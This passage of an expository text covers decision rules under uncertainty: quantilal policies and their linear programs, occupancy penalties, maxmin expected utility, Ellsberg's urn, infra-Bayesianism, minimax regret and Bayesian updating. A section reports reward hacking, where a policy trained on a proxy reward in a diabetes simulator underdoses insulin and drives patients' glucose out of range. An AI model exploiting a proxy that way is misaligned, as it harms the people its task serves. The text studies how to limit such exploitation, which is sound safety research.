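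The equilibrium costs reflect the same constraint. When the agent makes a single choice, the adversary reduces every action the agent uses to the value of the game. In the sequential problem, C is still worth 4 after its hidden cost is subtracted, which is twice the value of the game, and A is worth nothing. The agent accepts A because it can reach C only through c.

We can add a fourth action, d, which the baseline never takes and which leads to B with probability 2/3 and to C with probability 1/3. Playing d every time gives exactly the state quantilizer's target distribution, so the guarantee rises to 2.67. The single-choice rule would forbid d because the baseline gives it a probability of zero. The MDP version allows an action that the baseline never takes if it leads only to states that the baseline already visits.

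This freedom is valuable, but it depends heavily on how the designer describes the states. If "few infections" is a single state, the ministry can reach it equally well by offering a popular vaccine or by locking people in their homes. A designer who worries about such methods can include the last action in the state. Then d leads to states the baseline never visits, so the rule excludes it again.

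### The form of a quantilal policy

A policy may depend on the whole history, so there are infinitely many policies, and it isn't obvious that any of them is best. Kosoy's proof that a best policy exists uses the fact that the set of all policies is compact, which means roughly that a sequence of better and better policies can't approach a limit outside the set. The guarantee also never drops suddenly at the limit of such a sequence, so some policy attains the highest guarantee.

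At least one quantilal policy is a Markov policy, which uses only the current state and the number of steps so far. The proof takes any quantilal policy and averages its action probabilities over the histories that reach the same state at the same step, weighting each history by its probability. Suppose two equally likely histories lead to "few infections" in month three, and the policy relaxes restrictions with probability 0.2 after one and 0.8 after the other. The averaged policy relaxes them with probability 0.5 after both. The probability of each state in month four stays the same, and repeating the argument shows that this holds for every later month. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy distribution and hence the same guarantee.

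With the geometric discounting used here, the agent can ignore the date as well, because some quantilal policy is stationary. For each state s, its probability of taking action a is the discounted share of time the original policy spends in s and takes a, divided by Z(s). The proof uses a special property of geometric discounting. A random time with probabilities (1 − λ)λⁿ is either the start, with probability 1 − λ, or one step after another random time of the same kind. An occupancy distribution therefore satisfies

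Z = (1 − λ)ζ₀ + λ × (the distribution one step after Z).

This equation has only one solution for a given stationary policy. The original policy's Z satisfies the equation for the averaged policy, so it is also the averaged policy's occupancy distribution.

Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy sometimes has to randomise. In the three-state example, always playing *a* guarantees −1.43, always playing *b* guarantees −1, and always playing *c* guarantees 0. All three are worse than the baseline, but an even mixture of *b* and *c* is better than the baseline by 1.2.

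A quantilal agent's optimal policy also generally depends on the starting distribution, whereas in an ordinary MDP the agent can use the same optimal policy wherever it starts. This is because the adversary has one budget for all the states together, and the best place to use it depends on where the agent is likely to go. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies a related problem with known transitions and uncertain rewards. It proves that planning for the worst reward function in a given set is equivalent to planning with a penalty on the policy determined by that set. In one of its main cases, the reward error at each state has a separate limit, so the adversary cannot move its budget from one state to another.

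### Computing the policy

A problem with 100 states and 10 actions has 10¹⁰⁰ stationary policies that never randomise, and the best policy may not be among them. The agent can still find a quantilal policy efficiently by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

In Kosoy's program the unknowns are the quantilal value v and a number φ(s, a) for each state and action, the discounted share of time the agent spends in s and takes a. The program maximises v under these conditions:

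- The φ(s, a) are non-negative and add up to 1.
- For every state t, the sum of φ(t, a) over actions equals (1 − λ)ζ₀(t) plus λ times the sum of T(t | s, a)φ(s, a) over all s and a.
- φ(s, a) = 0 in every state the baseline never visits.
- For every state s the baseline does visit, v ≤ (expected reward) − η × Z(s)/Z_σ(s), where Z(s) is the sum of φ(s, a) over actions.

The condition on each state t is the equation for Z, written out in full, from the proof that some quantilal policy is stationary. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) uses the same condition to restate ordinary reward maximisation as a linear program. The limits on v are new. Each corresponds to a pure strategy in which the adversary puts the whole budget on a single state. Every other way of allocating the budget is a mixture of these strategies, so an agent that does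 well enough against each of them does well enough against all permitted costs.

Once the program has a solution, the agent plays a in state s with probability φ(s, a)/Z(s). It can do anything in states it never reaches. For 100 states and 10 actions, the program has 1,001 unknowns. If all the numbers in the problem are rational, the method finds an exact quantilal policy with rational probabilities in polynomial time.

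An earlier program of Kosoy's approaches the same game from the adversary's side. It looks for hidden costs P and a number V(s) for each state such that, for every action a,

V(s) ≥ (1 − λ)(R(s) − ηP(s)) + λ × Σ T(t | s, a)V(t).

V(s) is then an upper bound on what any policy can achieve from s onwards against those costs. Minimising the average of V over the starting states gives the quantilal value. This minimisation doesn't directly give the agent's policy, so Kosoy first found one by imposing a minimum probability on one action at a time and checking whether the value fell. This method can get arbitrarily close to a quantilal policy, but the program over φ made it unnecessary.

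The adversary's program also shows how the value responds to changes in the problem. A linear program has a best solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow, and one finds each corner by solving a set of linear equations. The solution is a ratio of polynomials in the problem's parameters. There are finitely many sets of equations to consider, so the quantilal value is piecewise rational, meaning that it follows one of a finite number of such formulas in each part of the parameter space. It is also continuous, so there is no jump where one formula takes over from another. In the three-state example the formulas are simple:

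| Penalty weight | Quantilal policy | Quantilal value |
|---|---|---|
| η below 0.2 | Always c | 5 − 5η |
| η between 0.2 and 1.8 | b and c equally | 4.5 − 2.5η |
| η above 1.8 | Baseline | 1.8 − η |

A small error in η can therefore change the policy abruptly, but it changes the guarantee only slightly. The same reasoning applies to the discount factor. If the baseline is stationary, the quantilal value converges as λ approaches 1 and the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The value always lies between the lowest reward minus η and the highest reward, so the formula that applies near λ = 1 stays bounded. The result is easier for ordinary optimal policies, because one fixed policy is optimal for every λ close enough to 1, whereas a quantilal policy may keep changing slightly as λ approaches 1.

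Polynomial time here means polynomial in the number of states, so the computation can still be slow. A ministry that describes its situation by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. The agent must also know Z_σ. It can calculate Z_σ if the baseline is an explicit stationary policy, but if the baseline is the way people have always run the ministry, somebody has to estimate Z_σ from records.

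### Limiting actions is not enough

Comparing the agent's action probabilities with the baseline's in each state, without considering where the actions lead, is easier but can fail badly over several steps because the ratios multiply. Suppose the baseline reaches a dangerous state only after three unusual choices in a row, each with probability 0.1. An agent that is twice as likely to make each choice reaches the state eight times as often. With ten such choices, it would reach the state about a thousand times as often.

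Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found this pattern in a diabetes treatment simulator (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024). The proxy reward favoured saving money on insulin, and a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the baseline pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost all penalties on action distributions fail, in general, to guarantee any improvement in true reward.

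Their own penalty on occupancy is the χ² divergence, which is the average of Z_π/Z_σ − 1 over the time the agent spends in each state and action. This average is a milder penalty than the maximum ratio, but their guarantee needs a stronger assumption. The designer has to know how closely the proxy and the true reward correlate under the baseline, and how much the proxy varies there, whereas the quantilal guarantee needs only a bound on the average hidden cost. Brekelmans and colleagues also analyse KL penalties as games. Instead of having a fixed budget, their adversary incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of each change it makes to the reward, so the penalty soon becomes too large for it to concentrate everything on one rare state.

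In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues report a true reward of −72.6 thousand for the baseline and −599.0 thousand for a policy trained on the proxy with no penalty. The best penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the baseline, while the best penalty on occupancy gave −47.6 thousand. Occupancy penalties also did better than action penalties in the traffic and pandemic simulations, though not in every form. In the traffic simulation, a χ² penalty on states alone gave −2.18 thousand, worse than the −1.29 thousand for the same penalty on actions. This exception is relevant to the quantilal rule, which also depends only on states.

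None of the experiments used the maximum ratio, so these results support occupancy limits in general but are only indirect evidence for the quantilal rule. The figures are medians of five runs, each at the penalty weight that produced the highest true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the weight that way.

Any limit based on occupancy also has a drawback, because it treats a rare state the same way whether the state is wonderful or disastrous. Suppose the baseline spends 1% of its time in each of two states. The first has a proxy reward of 10 and a true value of 10, and the second has a proxy reward of 12 and a true value of −50. If the agent can reach both equally easily, no value of η makes it prefer the first. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a tension of this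 kind between stopping an agent from exploiting its reward and letting it improve. The paper's alternative needs no reference policy, but it does need a set of past experiences free of exploitation.

The difficulty is greatest when success is rare under the baseline. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a program that learns to fill in Sudoku grids by imitating people but can't follow their reasoning, so it almost never solves a puzzle. If this program is the baseline and succeeds one time in a million, an agent with a maximum ratio of 100 can succeed at most one time in ten thousand, even if it knows how to solve every puzzle.

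## Maxmin expected utility

A quantilal policy protects an agent that knows how its environment works but may be wrong about how good each state is. Maxmin expected utility is for an agent that trusts its utilities but can narrow the probabilities down only to a set of priors, C. It scores each act by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in C and takes the act with the highest score:

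max over f of min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Suppose the health ministry knows only that its vaccine blocks transmission with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.8. Across that range, the minimum expected utility is 42 if the ministry starts with older people and 26 if it starts with schoolchildren. The ministry starts with older people because that plan has the higher minimum.

A Bayesian can reply that a plan's floor is only one fact about it and shouldn't decide the choice alone. The best argument that it should comes from a thought experiment about bets.

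### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) describes a hypothetical urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Each of four bets pays $100 on certain colours and nothing on the rest. Let $100 have utility 1 and $0 have utility 0, and let b be the probability of drawing black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

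| Bet | Pays on | Expected utility | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Black | b | 0 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III. No value of b fits both choices, because the first requires b to be below 1/3 and the second requires 1 − b to be below 2/3, which puts b above 1/3. Assigning red a probability other than 1/3 doesn't remove the conflict. Preferring I to II means treating red as more probable than black, while preferring IV to III means treating "black or yellow" as more probable than "red or yellow", and therefore black as more probable than red.

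The lowest expected utilities do fit, since 1/3 is more than 0 and 2/3 is more than 1/3. Any range for b that extends both below and above 1/3 produces the same two choices, even one as narrow as 0.32 to 0.35, so the agent doesn't have to be completely ignorant about the 60 balls.

These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires the agent to ignore any outcome in which both options pay the same. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay $100, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. But adding a prize on yellow changes what the agent knows about the odds of winning. It turns the bet on black, whose odds are unknown, into a bet with a known chance of 2/3, and it turns the bet on red, whose odds are known, into one with unknown odds.

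Ellsberg informally put the bets to a small and unusual sample of colleagues, many of them leading decision theorists. Some, including the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's axioms. Others saw that their choices contradicted the axioms, thought it over and still stood by their choices. Savage himself was in this group when Ellsberg last asked him. These considered answers carry more weight than hasty survey answers would, because Savage had defended his axioms as rules that a reasonable person would want to follow on reflection.

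The forum writer So8res retells a related example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In one tennis match the players are evenly matched. In another, one player is far better, but the bettor has no idea which. A Bayesian gives each player in both matches a one-half chance of winning, yet people tend to prefer betting on the even match. A set of priors distinguishes the two cases, because a player's probability of winning is exactly 1/2 in the first match but ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in the second.

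So8res thinks much of this behaviour has other causes, the most persuasive of which is suspicion. If whoever offers the bets may also have filled the urn, a Bayesian will expect few black balls when offered bet II and many when offered bet III, and will choose I and IV. These choices are consistent because the agent's beliefs about the urn depend on which bet it is offered. Suspicion probably explains much of the caution in real markets, where people seldom offer bets they expect to lose. It explains less well why theorists kept their choices in an imaginary experiment where nobody stood to gain from how the urn was filled.

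### Why hedging matters

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, identified the consistency conditions that an agent satisfies if it always chooses by the worst prior in a set. The 1989 journal version, *Maxmin expected utility*, has the same axioms and main theorem.

In this framework, an act gives the agent a lottery with known probabilities in each state, so acts can be mixed. An even mixture of acts f and g gives the agent, in every state, an equal chance of f's lottery or g's.

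Under the standard theory's independence axiom, mixing two acts with the same third act never changes which of the two is better. The urn shows how this can fail. An agent with the full range for b prefers the bet on red, with a floor of 1/3, to the bet on black, with a floor of 0. If each is mixed evenly with a bet on yellow, the agent prefers the mixture with black. That mixture wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because the total number of black and yellow balls is fixed. The mixture of red and yellow can fall to 1/6, if there are no yellow balls. The preference reverses because a bet on yellow hedges a bet on black but not a bet on red.

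Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weaken independence so that it allows for hedging. Their axioms are as follows.

- **Weak order.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Certainty independence.** If the agent prefers f to g, it also prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, and conversely, provided that h is a constant act, which gives the same lottery in every state.
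- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
- **Monotonicity.** If f gives a result at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy.** The agent is not indifferent among all acts.

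Certainty independence and uncertainty aversion are the only unusual axioms. Mixing f and g with a constant act adds the same amount in every state, so it can't hedge anything and gives no reason to change their order. Gilboa and Schmeidler also find certainty independence easier to accept than standard independence, since mixing with a constant is easier to picture than mixing with an arbitrary act. Uncertainty aversion covers cases like black and yellow, where the agent values both bets at 0 and a coin toss between them at 1/3.

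Ellsberg notes that his subjects could not choose their colour freely. In experiments where subjects could, such as some by the statistician Howard Raiffa, he says they might toss a coin to pick a colour and so change their view of the unknown urn. As with penalty kicks, this hedge works only if the urn's contents don't depend on the toss.

### From the axioms to a set of priors

The theorem states that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the agent weakly prefers f to g if and only if

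min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Adding the sixth axiom makes C unique too. "Convex" means any weighted average of two distributions in C is also in C, and "closed" means C includes its own boundary. Neither requirement changes any decision, because an average of two priors never gives an act a lower expected utility than the worse of the two.

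The proof first finds u. Among constant acts, certainty independence is just the ordinary independence axiom, so the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supplies a utility function for them. Next, each act f is exactly as good as some constant act. Let I be the utility of that constant. By monotonicity, I depends only on the list of utilities that f yields across the states, which can be written a. The two unusual axioms then become statements about I:

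- Certainty independence gives I(a + k) = I(a) + k for any constant k, and I(ta) = t × I(a) for any positive t.
- Uncertainty aversion gives I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b).

A function with these properties is concave, so its graph is the lower edge of a collection of flat planes that touch it from above. Each plane corresponds to a weighted sum of the utilities in a. Monotonicity means none of the weights is negative. Since adding k to every utility adds k to I, the weights in each plane sum to 1. The weights are therefore probabilities, each weighted sum is an expected utility, and I(a) is the lowest of these expected utilities.

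The urn illustrates the inequality. A bet on black is worth 0 to the agent because there may be no black balls, and a bet on yellow is worth 0 because there may be no yellow ones. Bet IV pays whenever either of these bets does, and it is worth 2/3, more than their sum of 0. If the inequality were always an equality, one plane would be enough, and the agent would have a single prior.

This gives maxmin expected utility much the same basis as Savage's theory, since the rule follows from a list of reasonable-looking conditions on the agent. It also has the weakness that Manski finds in Savage's theory. The set C summarises the agent's preferences, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the set is sensible. Manski regards such theorems as interpretations of behaviour, not as advice, because they assume an agent that already knows how it would choose. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer a second reading,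 in which C contains the distributions that a statistician considers possible. An agent can then use the rule as advice, but it needs evidence or argument to decide which distributions belong in C.

### Wald's maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald had recommended an older and blunter rule for cases where the experimenter has no prior. Wald's maximin looks at the worst state for each act and chooses the act that does best there:

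max over f of min over s of u(f(s)).

If C contains every distribution over the states, maxmin expected utility is the maximin rule, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on an act's worst state, which makes the act's lowest expected utility equal to its lowest utility. If C contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. Manski places maxmin expected utility between the case where a planner has a complete distribution and the case where the planner has none, and notes that statisticians call it Γ-maximin.

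The size of the set matters for Ellsberg's bets. If the states are the three colours, all four bets have a worst payoff of nothing. Wald's rule is then indifferent among them, as Ellsberg points out, and can't explain the usual choices. This description of the states leaves out the fact that exactly a third of the balls are red. An agent can include it by treating the 61 possible contents of the urn as the states and the chance of winning as the payoff. Wald's rule then gives the four bets 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, just as maxmin expected utility does. Wald's own theory is similar, since each of his states fixes the probabilities of the data. The agent's choices therefore depend less on which of the two rules it uses than on how much of the known probability it includes when it describes its problem.

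### Infra-Bayesianism

Since 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a theory of learning agents along these lines, called infra-Bayesianism. An environment specifies the probability of each observation after every possible history of actions and observations. A Bayesian agent's hypothesis is one environment, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in the simplest case, a closed convex set of environments. The agent values a policy by its lowest expected utility in the set. The general version, an infradistribution, also allows members of the set to have different scale factors and added constants. In the closely related robust Markov decision processes, the agent plans for the worst of several transition laws.

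The motive is a limitation of Bayesian learning, whose usual guarantees assume that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. A real environment contains the learner itself and other agents as complicated as it is, so the learner may be unable to represent any hypothesis that is exactly right. A set of probability distributions can describe one part of the environment correctly and leave the rest unspecified.

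For example, suppose an agent predicts a long series of zeros and ones and gets a point for each correct prediction. Every second digit is 1, and the rest come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. The agent's hypothesis can be the set of all environments in which every second digit is 1. If it predicts 1 at those places and tosses a coin at the others, it expects to be right three-quarters of the time in every environment in the set, provided that each digit is independent of the toss used to predict it. A Bayesian agent with many hypotheses about the other digits, all of them wrong, might do as well or better, but the usual theorems don't guarantee it.

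An infra-Bayesian agent can also have several hypotheses and give them ordinary probabilities. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ, the value of a policy is

Σ wᵢ × (the policy's lowest expected utility in set i).

This is still maxmin expected utility, applied to the single set of all mixtures that take one environment from each hypothesis and combine them with the weights wᵢ. The weights matter for one version of the objection that worst-case planning is too pessimistic.

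### The charge of pessimism

Suppose the ministry learns that p is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.99. Both plans do worse when the vaccine fails to block transmission, so the rule compares them only at p = 0.4. Starting with older people is worth 44 there and starting with schoolchildren 42, so the ministry starts with older people. If p is really 0.99, this choice does worse than starting with schoolchildren by 39.3, or nearly 4,000 hospital admissions. The most it can gain over that plan is 2, at p = 0.4. Evidence that raises the upper end of the range doesn't change the decision.

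So8res describes a similar loss with a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and another does the reverse. A maxmin agent refuses each bet on its own because each has a lowest expected value of −6 cents. A Bayesian with any single probability for heads would take at least one of them. The maxmin agent accepts both together, since they pay 10 cents for certain. But if the bets come one at a time and the agent treats each as a separate decision, it refuses both and gains nothing. So8res concludes that although a rational agent could be built to dislike ambiguity, the dislike is a bias in people.

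The loss can be much larger in public policy. Suppose a new technology would produce anything from a loss of $10 million a year to a gain of $2 billion, compared with a ban, and nobody can say how likely either is. A regulator who follows maximin would ban it. The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought the rule plausible mainly when three conditions hold together: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options have outcomes that one could hardly accept. The technology meets only the first. When all three hold, maximin is sound but close to trivial, because the chooser cares little about the gains given up, whereas most disputed policies involve gains that people value a great deal.

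A government that tried to prevent every worst case would also run out of money. It might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to prevent, alongside less severe harms that it knows are likely. Paying to prevent even a few of the catastrophes could leave it unable to deal with a serious harm that has a 90% chance of happening. Precautions can also be dangerous. Very rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions could raise energy prices and push people into poverty, and keeping everyone at home during an outbreak does harm every day.

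These last examples count against careless uses of maximin more than against the rule itself. Maximin compares the worst cases of all the options, including the precaution. If banning a crop could lead to famine, famine has to be counted among the ban's possible outcomes. An official who lists only the dangers of going ahead is not following maximin. The objection about lost benefits still applies, because maximin ignores every outcome of an option except the worst.

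### Smaller sets and doomed worlds

An agent can reduce the loss by using a smaller set of probabilities. If the ministry could justify a lower limit for p above 3/7, it would start with schoolchildren. Economists objected to Rawls that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose by maximin, and bounding the probabilities answers much of that objection. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 100 unless it causes a disaster worth −10,000, and the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%. An agent following Wald's rule considers only the −10,000 and rejects the technology. An agent using maxmin expected utility assumes a 0.05% chance of disaster, values the technology at 94.95, and accepts it.

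Ellsberg's own proposal shrinks the set in a systematic way. The agent picks a best estimate of the probabilities and a degree of confidence ρ in it, between 0 and 1. It scores each act by

ρ × (expected utility under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility in the set).

This equals the lowest expected utility over a smaller set, in which every prior has moved a fraction ρ of the way towards the estimate. If the ministry's estimate of p is 0.7 and it can't rule out any value, the lowest p in the smaller set is 0.7ρ. The ministry starts with schoolchildren when ρ is above about 0.61. The proposal lets the ministry adjust its caution, but the ministry has to defend a value for ρ as well as an estimate of p.

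A harder case arises when the set contains a world in which almost nothing the agent does can help. Suppose a new strain might make every vaccination plan worthless, while hiring extra nurses would prevent 100 admissions, a utility of 1, with or without the strain. In an ordinary season, vaccinating older people first has a utility of at least 40. If the set includes both kinds of season and assigns them no probabilities, the worst-case utility is 0 for vaccination and 1 for nursing. A ministry following maxmin therefore cancels its vaccination campaign and hires nurses, because only the season with the new strain affects its choice.

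Ordinary weights on the two hypotheses change this. If the doomed season has a weight of 0.05, vaccination is worth 0.95 × 40 = 38 and nursing is still worth 1. Vaccination stays ahead as long as the weight of the ordinary season is above one in forty. Without the nursing option, the doomed season wouldn't affect the ranking of plans, because every plan would score the same there. The same is true of a hypothesis under which everything goes very well whatever the agent does.

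This reply works only if the agent has the weights. If it has no idea how probable the doomed season is, it has to put both seasons in one set, and the doomed season no longer drops out of the comparison. Every vaccination plan then has the same minimum of 0, so a trivial difference can decide between these plans and any other option. The infra-Bayesian answer therefore depends on treating some of the uncertainty as ordinary probability and keeping sets for the rest, which seems right for a ministry with experience of many winters.

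### Hurwicz's compromise

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed that an agent consider the best case as well as the worst. The agent scores each act by α × (best value) + (1 − α) × (worst value), where α is between 0 and 1 and measures the agent's optimism. With α = 0, this is maximin. Hurwicz proposed one version that uses the best and worst outcomes and another that uses the highest and lowest expected utilities over a set of priors.

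The second version accounts well for choices in the urn problem. Bet II scores 2α/3, against 1/3 for bet I, and bet III scores 1/3 + 2α/3, against 2/3 for bet IV. An agent with α below 1/2 prefers I and IV, the usual choices, while one with α above 1/2 prefers II and III, the pattern Ellsberg found in a minority of people.

For the new technology, any α above about 0.005 is enough to lift the ban. For the vaccination plans, with every value of p allowed, the ministry starts with schoolchildren when α exceeds 3/7. This is the same as the threshold for p because α acts exactly as a probability for a state when all the options do best in that state. A ministry that couldn't justify a number for p may find it no easier to justify one for α. It also loses the guarantee, because once α is above 0, the act with the highest score may not have the highest floor.

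### Minimax regret

Savage suggested another rule in 1951. The regret of an act in a state is the difference between the best utility available in that state and the utility the act gives. Minimax regret chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest:

min over f of max over s of [max over g of u(g(s)) − u(f(s))].

| | Regret if the vaccine blocks transmission | Regret if it protects only the vaccinated | Largest regret |
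|---|---|---|---|
| Older people first | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Schoolchildren first | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The ministry would start with schoolchildren, contrary to maximin. For the new technology, the largest regret is $2 billion with a ban and $10 million without one, so a planner using minimax regret would allow the technology. Manski prefers this rule because it measures how much a planner can lose, relative to the best available result, by not knowing the true state. Maximin and minimax regret agree in general only when the best available utility is the same in every state.

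Minimax regret also tends to favour diversification. Manski considers a planner who can give treatment A to some people and treatment B to others, where average welfare depends linearly on the shares. If either treatment might be better, the rule always splits the population between the two. The share that gets B is

(largest possible advantage of B) / (largest possible advantage of A + largest possible advantage of B).

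If the planner could use different vaccination plans in regions that don't infect each other, four-sevenths (40/70) of the regions would start with schoolchildren, and the largest regret would be about 17. A Bayesian or maximin planner in the same position would normally use one plan everywhere.

Manski and Aleksey Tetenov applied the idea to an early trial of the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients who got the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who got standard care alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial's investigators reported no benefit. For a trial of this design, Manski and Tetenov found that choosing the treatment with the better average result has a far smaller maximum regret than waiting for a significant difference.

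Regret does not explain the choices people typically make with Ellsberg's urn, though. Both pairs of bets have the same regrets, so the rule is indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a more serious objection, which is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the ministry could also spend part of its vaccine budget on antiviral drugs. This plan is worth 30 if the vaccine blocks transmission and 60 if it doesn't, because more people are then ill and can be treated. The largest regrets become 40 for older people first, 50 for schoolchildren first and 60 for the drugs. The ministry now starts with older people, although the only thing that has changed is the arrival of a plan it rejects. Maximin never reverses its ranking of two acts in this way. Manski replies that such a reversal matters only if it harms welfare, and he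 points out that the rule never selects a dominated act when its choice is unique. (An act is dominated if some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.)

That is a fair defence against the charge of inconsistency, but the rule still has a drawback for an agent that wants a guarantee. With the original two plans, starting with schoolchildren everywhere guarantees only 10, and dividing the regions raises that only to about 23. Starting with older people everywhere guarantees 40.

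## Bayesian rules and their robust versions

Maximin and minimax regret let the health ministry choose a vaccination plan without judging how likely the vaccine is to block transmission. A Bayesian thinks the ministry should make that judgement even when the evidence is thin, and revise it as more evidence comes in.

### The Bayesian mixture

A Bayesian agent lists the environments it considers possible and gives environment i a positive weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. These weights are its prior. If environment i gives an observation e the probability Pᵢ(e), the Bayesian mixture gives it the weighted average

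P(e) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(e).

The agent values a policy by the same kind of average, the sum of wᵢ times the policy's expected utility in environment i. When it observes e, it applies Bayes' rule, which changes each weight to

wᵢ × Pᵢ(e) / P(e).

An environment gains weight if it made e more probable than the mixture did, and otherwise loses weight or stays level.

Suppose the ministry gives a weight of 0.4 to "the vaccine blocks transmission" and 0.6 to "it protects only the vaccinated". Starting with older people is then worth 44, and starting with schoolchildren is worth 42. Before deciding, the ministry can vaccinate the pupils of one school and count infections among their siblings. The chance of a low count is 0.6 if the vaccine blocks transmission and 0.2 if it doesn't.

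| | Blocks transmission | Protects only the vaccinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Chance of a low count | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Weight after a low count | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

After a low count, starting with schoolchildren is worth 63.3 and starting with older people is worth 46.7, so the ministry switches to schoolchildren. After a high count, the weight on blocking falls to 0.25 and the ministry still starts with older people, which is worth 42.5. The average over both results is 0.36 × 63.3 + 0.64 × 42.5 = 50. That is 6 more than the ministry expects without the study, so the study is worth running if it costs less than the benefit of preventing 600 admissions.

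The ministry could also decide in advance what to do after each result. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter on decision theory for economists, shows that this is equivalent to waiting for the result, updating the prior, and then choosing. The expected utility of a complete plan is a sum with one term for each possible result. Dividing a term by the probability of its result turns the prior into the updated weights and does not change which choice is best. The only condition is that a choice after one result must not restrict the choices available after another.

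Updating also brings the beliefs of people with different priors closer together. In the earlier example, one official put the probability of blocking at 0.6 and her colleague at 0.2. If the ministry repeats the study in ten schools and gets six low counts and four high ones, the first official moves to 0.99 and the second to 0.92. Both now want to start with schoolchildren. Their beliefs converge only if both gave the true environment some weight at the start.

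### Where the prior comes from

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived a prior from an agent's preferences among acts. He required the following:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
- It obeys the sure-thing principle, so it ignores states in which two acts have the same outcome.
- It ranks outcomes in the same way in every state.
- Which of two events it would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
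- It isn't indifferent among all outcomes.
- If it prefers f to g, it can divide the states into finitely many events so minor that changing either act's outcome on any one of them doesn't reverse the preference.

An agent that meets all these conditions ranks acts by expected utility under exactly one probability distribution. Its utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

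The last condition makes the probabilities precise. Suppose an official can bet on the vaccine or on a fair wheel, for the same prize. If she prefers the vaccine to a wheel that wins 30% of the time, but prefers a wheel that wins 50% of the time to the vaccine, her probability of blocking lies between 0.3 and 0.5. More comparisons narrow the range, and because she can rank every pair of bets, it shrinks to a single number.

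Real officials reach that point. Savage knew this. He wrote to the philosopher Karl Popper in 1957 that he would adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision if he knew of one. The requirement to rank every pair of acts is therefore at least as open to dispute as the sure-thing principle that Ellsberg attacked.

A second argument, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concerns bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose the ministry will pay up to 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if the vaccine blocks transmission, and up to 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. Someone can sell it both tickets for 1.1. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the ministry is certain to lose 0.1. If its prices come from a single probability distribution, nobody can guarantee it a loss, because every bet at those prices has an expected gain of zero, and a bet that always loses would have a negative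 expected gain.

This argument assumes that the agent will buy and sell each ticket at the same price. An agent that follows maxmin expected utility, with p between 0.2 and 0.8, will pay at most 0.2 for either ticket and will sell one only for 0.8 or more. It can't lose for certain on these two tickets, since it pays at most 0.4 for a pair worth 1. The threat of sure loss therefore rules out prices that fit no prior, but it doesn't require the agent to buy and sell at the same price. However, an agent with a wide gap between its buying and selling prices will turn down many good bets.

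### The complete class theorem

Wald's argument for Bayesian rules assumes only that the agent avoids dominated acts. An act is admissible if no available act or mixture of acts dominates it. With finitely many states, a Bayesian whose prior gives every state a positive probability always chooses an admissible act, because any act or mixture that dominated it would have a higher average under that prior. A Bayesian who gives some state zero probability may choose a dominated act. For example, a ministry certain that its vaccine blocks transmission may be indifferent between two plans that differ only in the state where it doesn't, and so may choose the worse one.

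The complete class theorem is the converse. If there are finitely many states and the agent can mix its acts, every admissible act maximises expected utility under some prior. With two states, we can plot each act as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in those states. Mixtures fill in the area between the points. An admissible act lies on the upper right edge of this area, and some straight line touches the area there without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives two non-negative weights for the states, and scaling them to add up to 1 turns them into a prior.

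The antiviral plan from the discussion of minimax regret shows what the theorem can detect.

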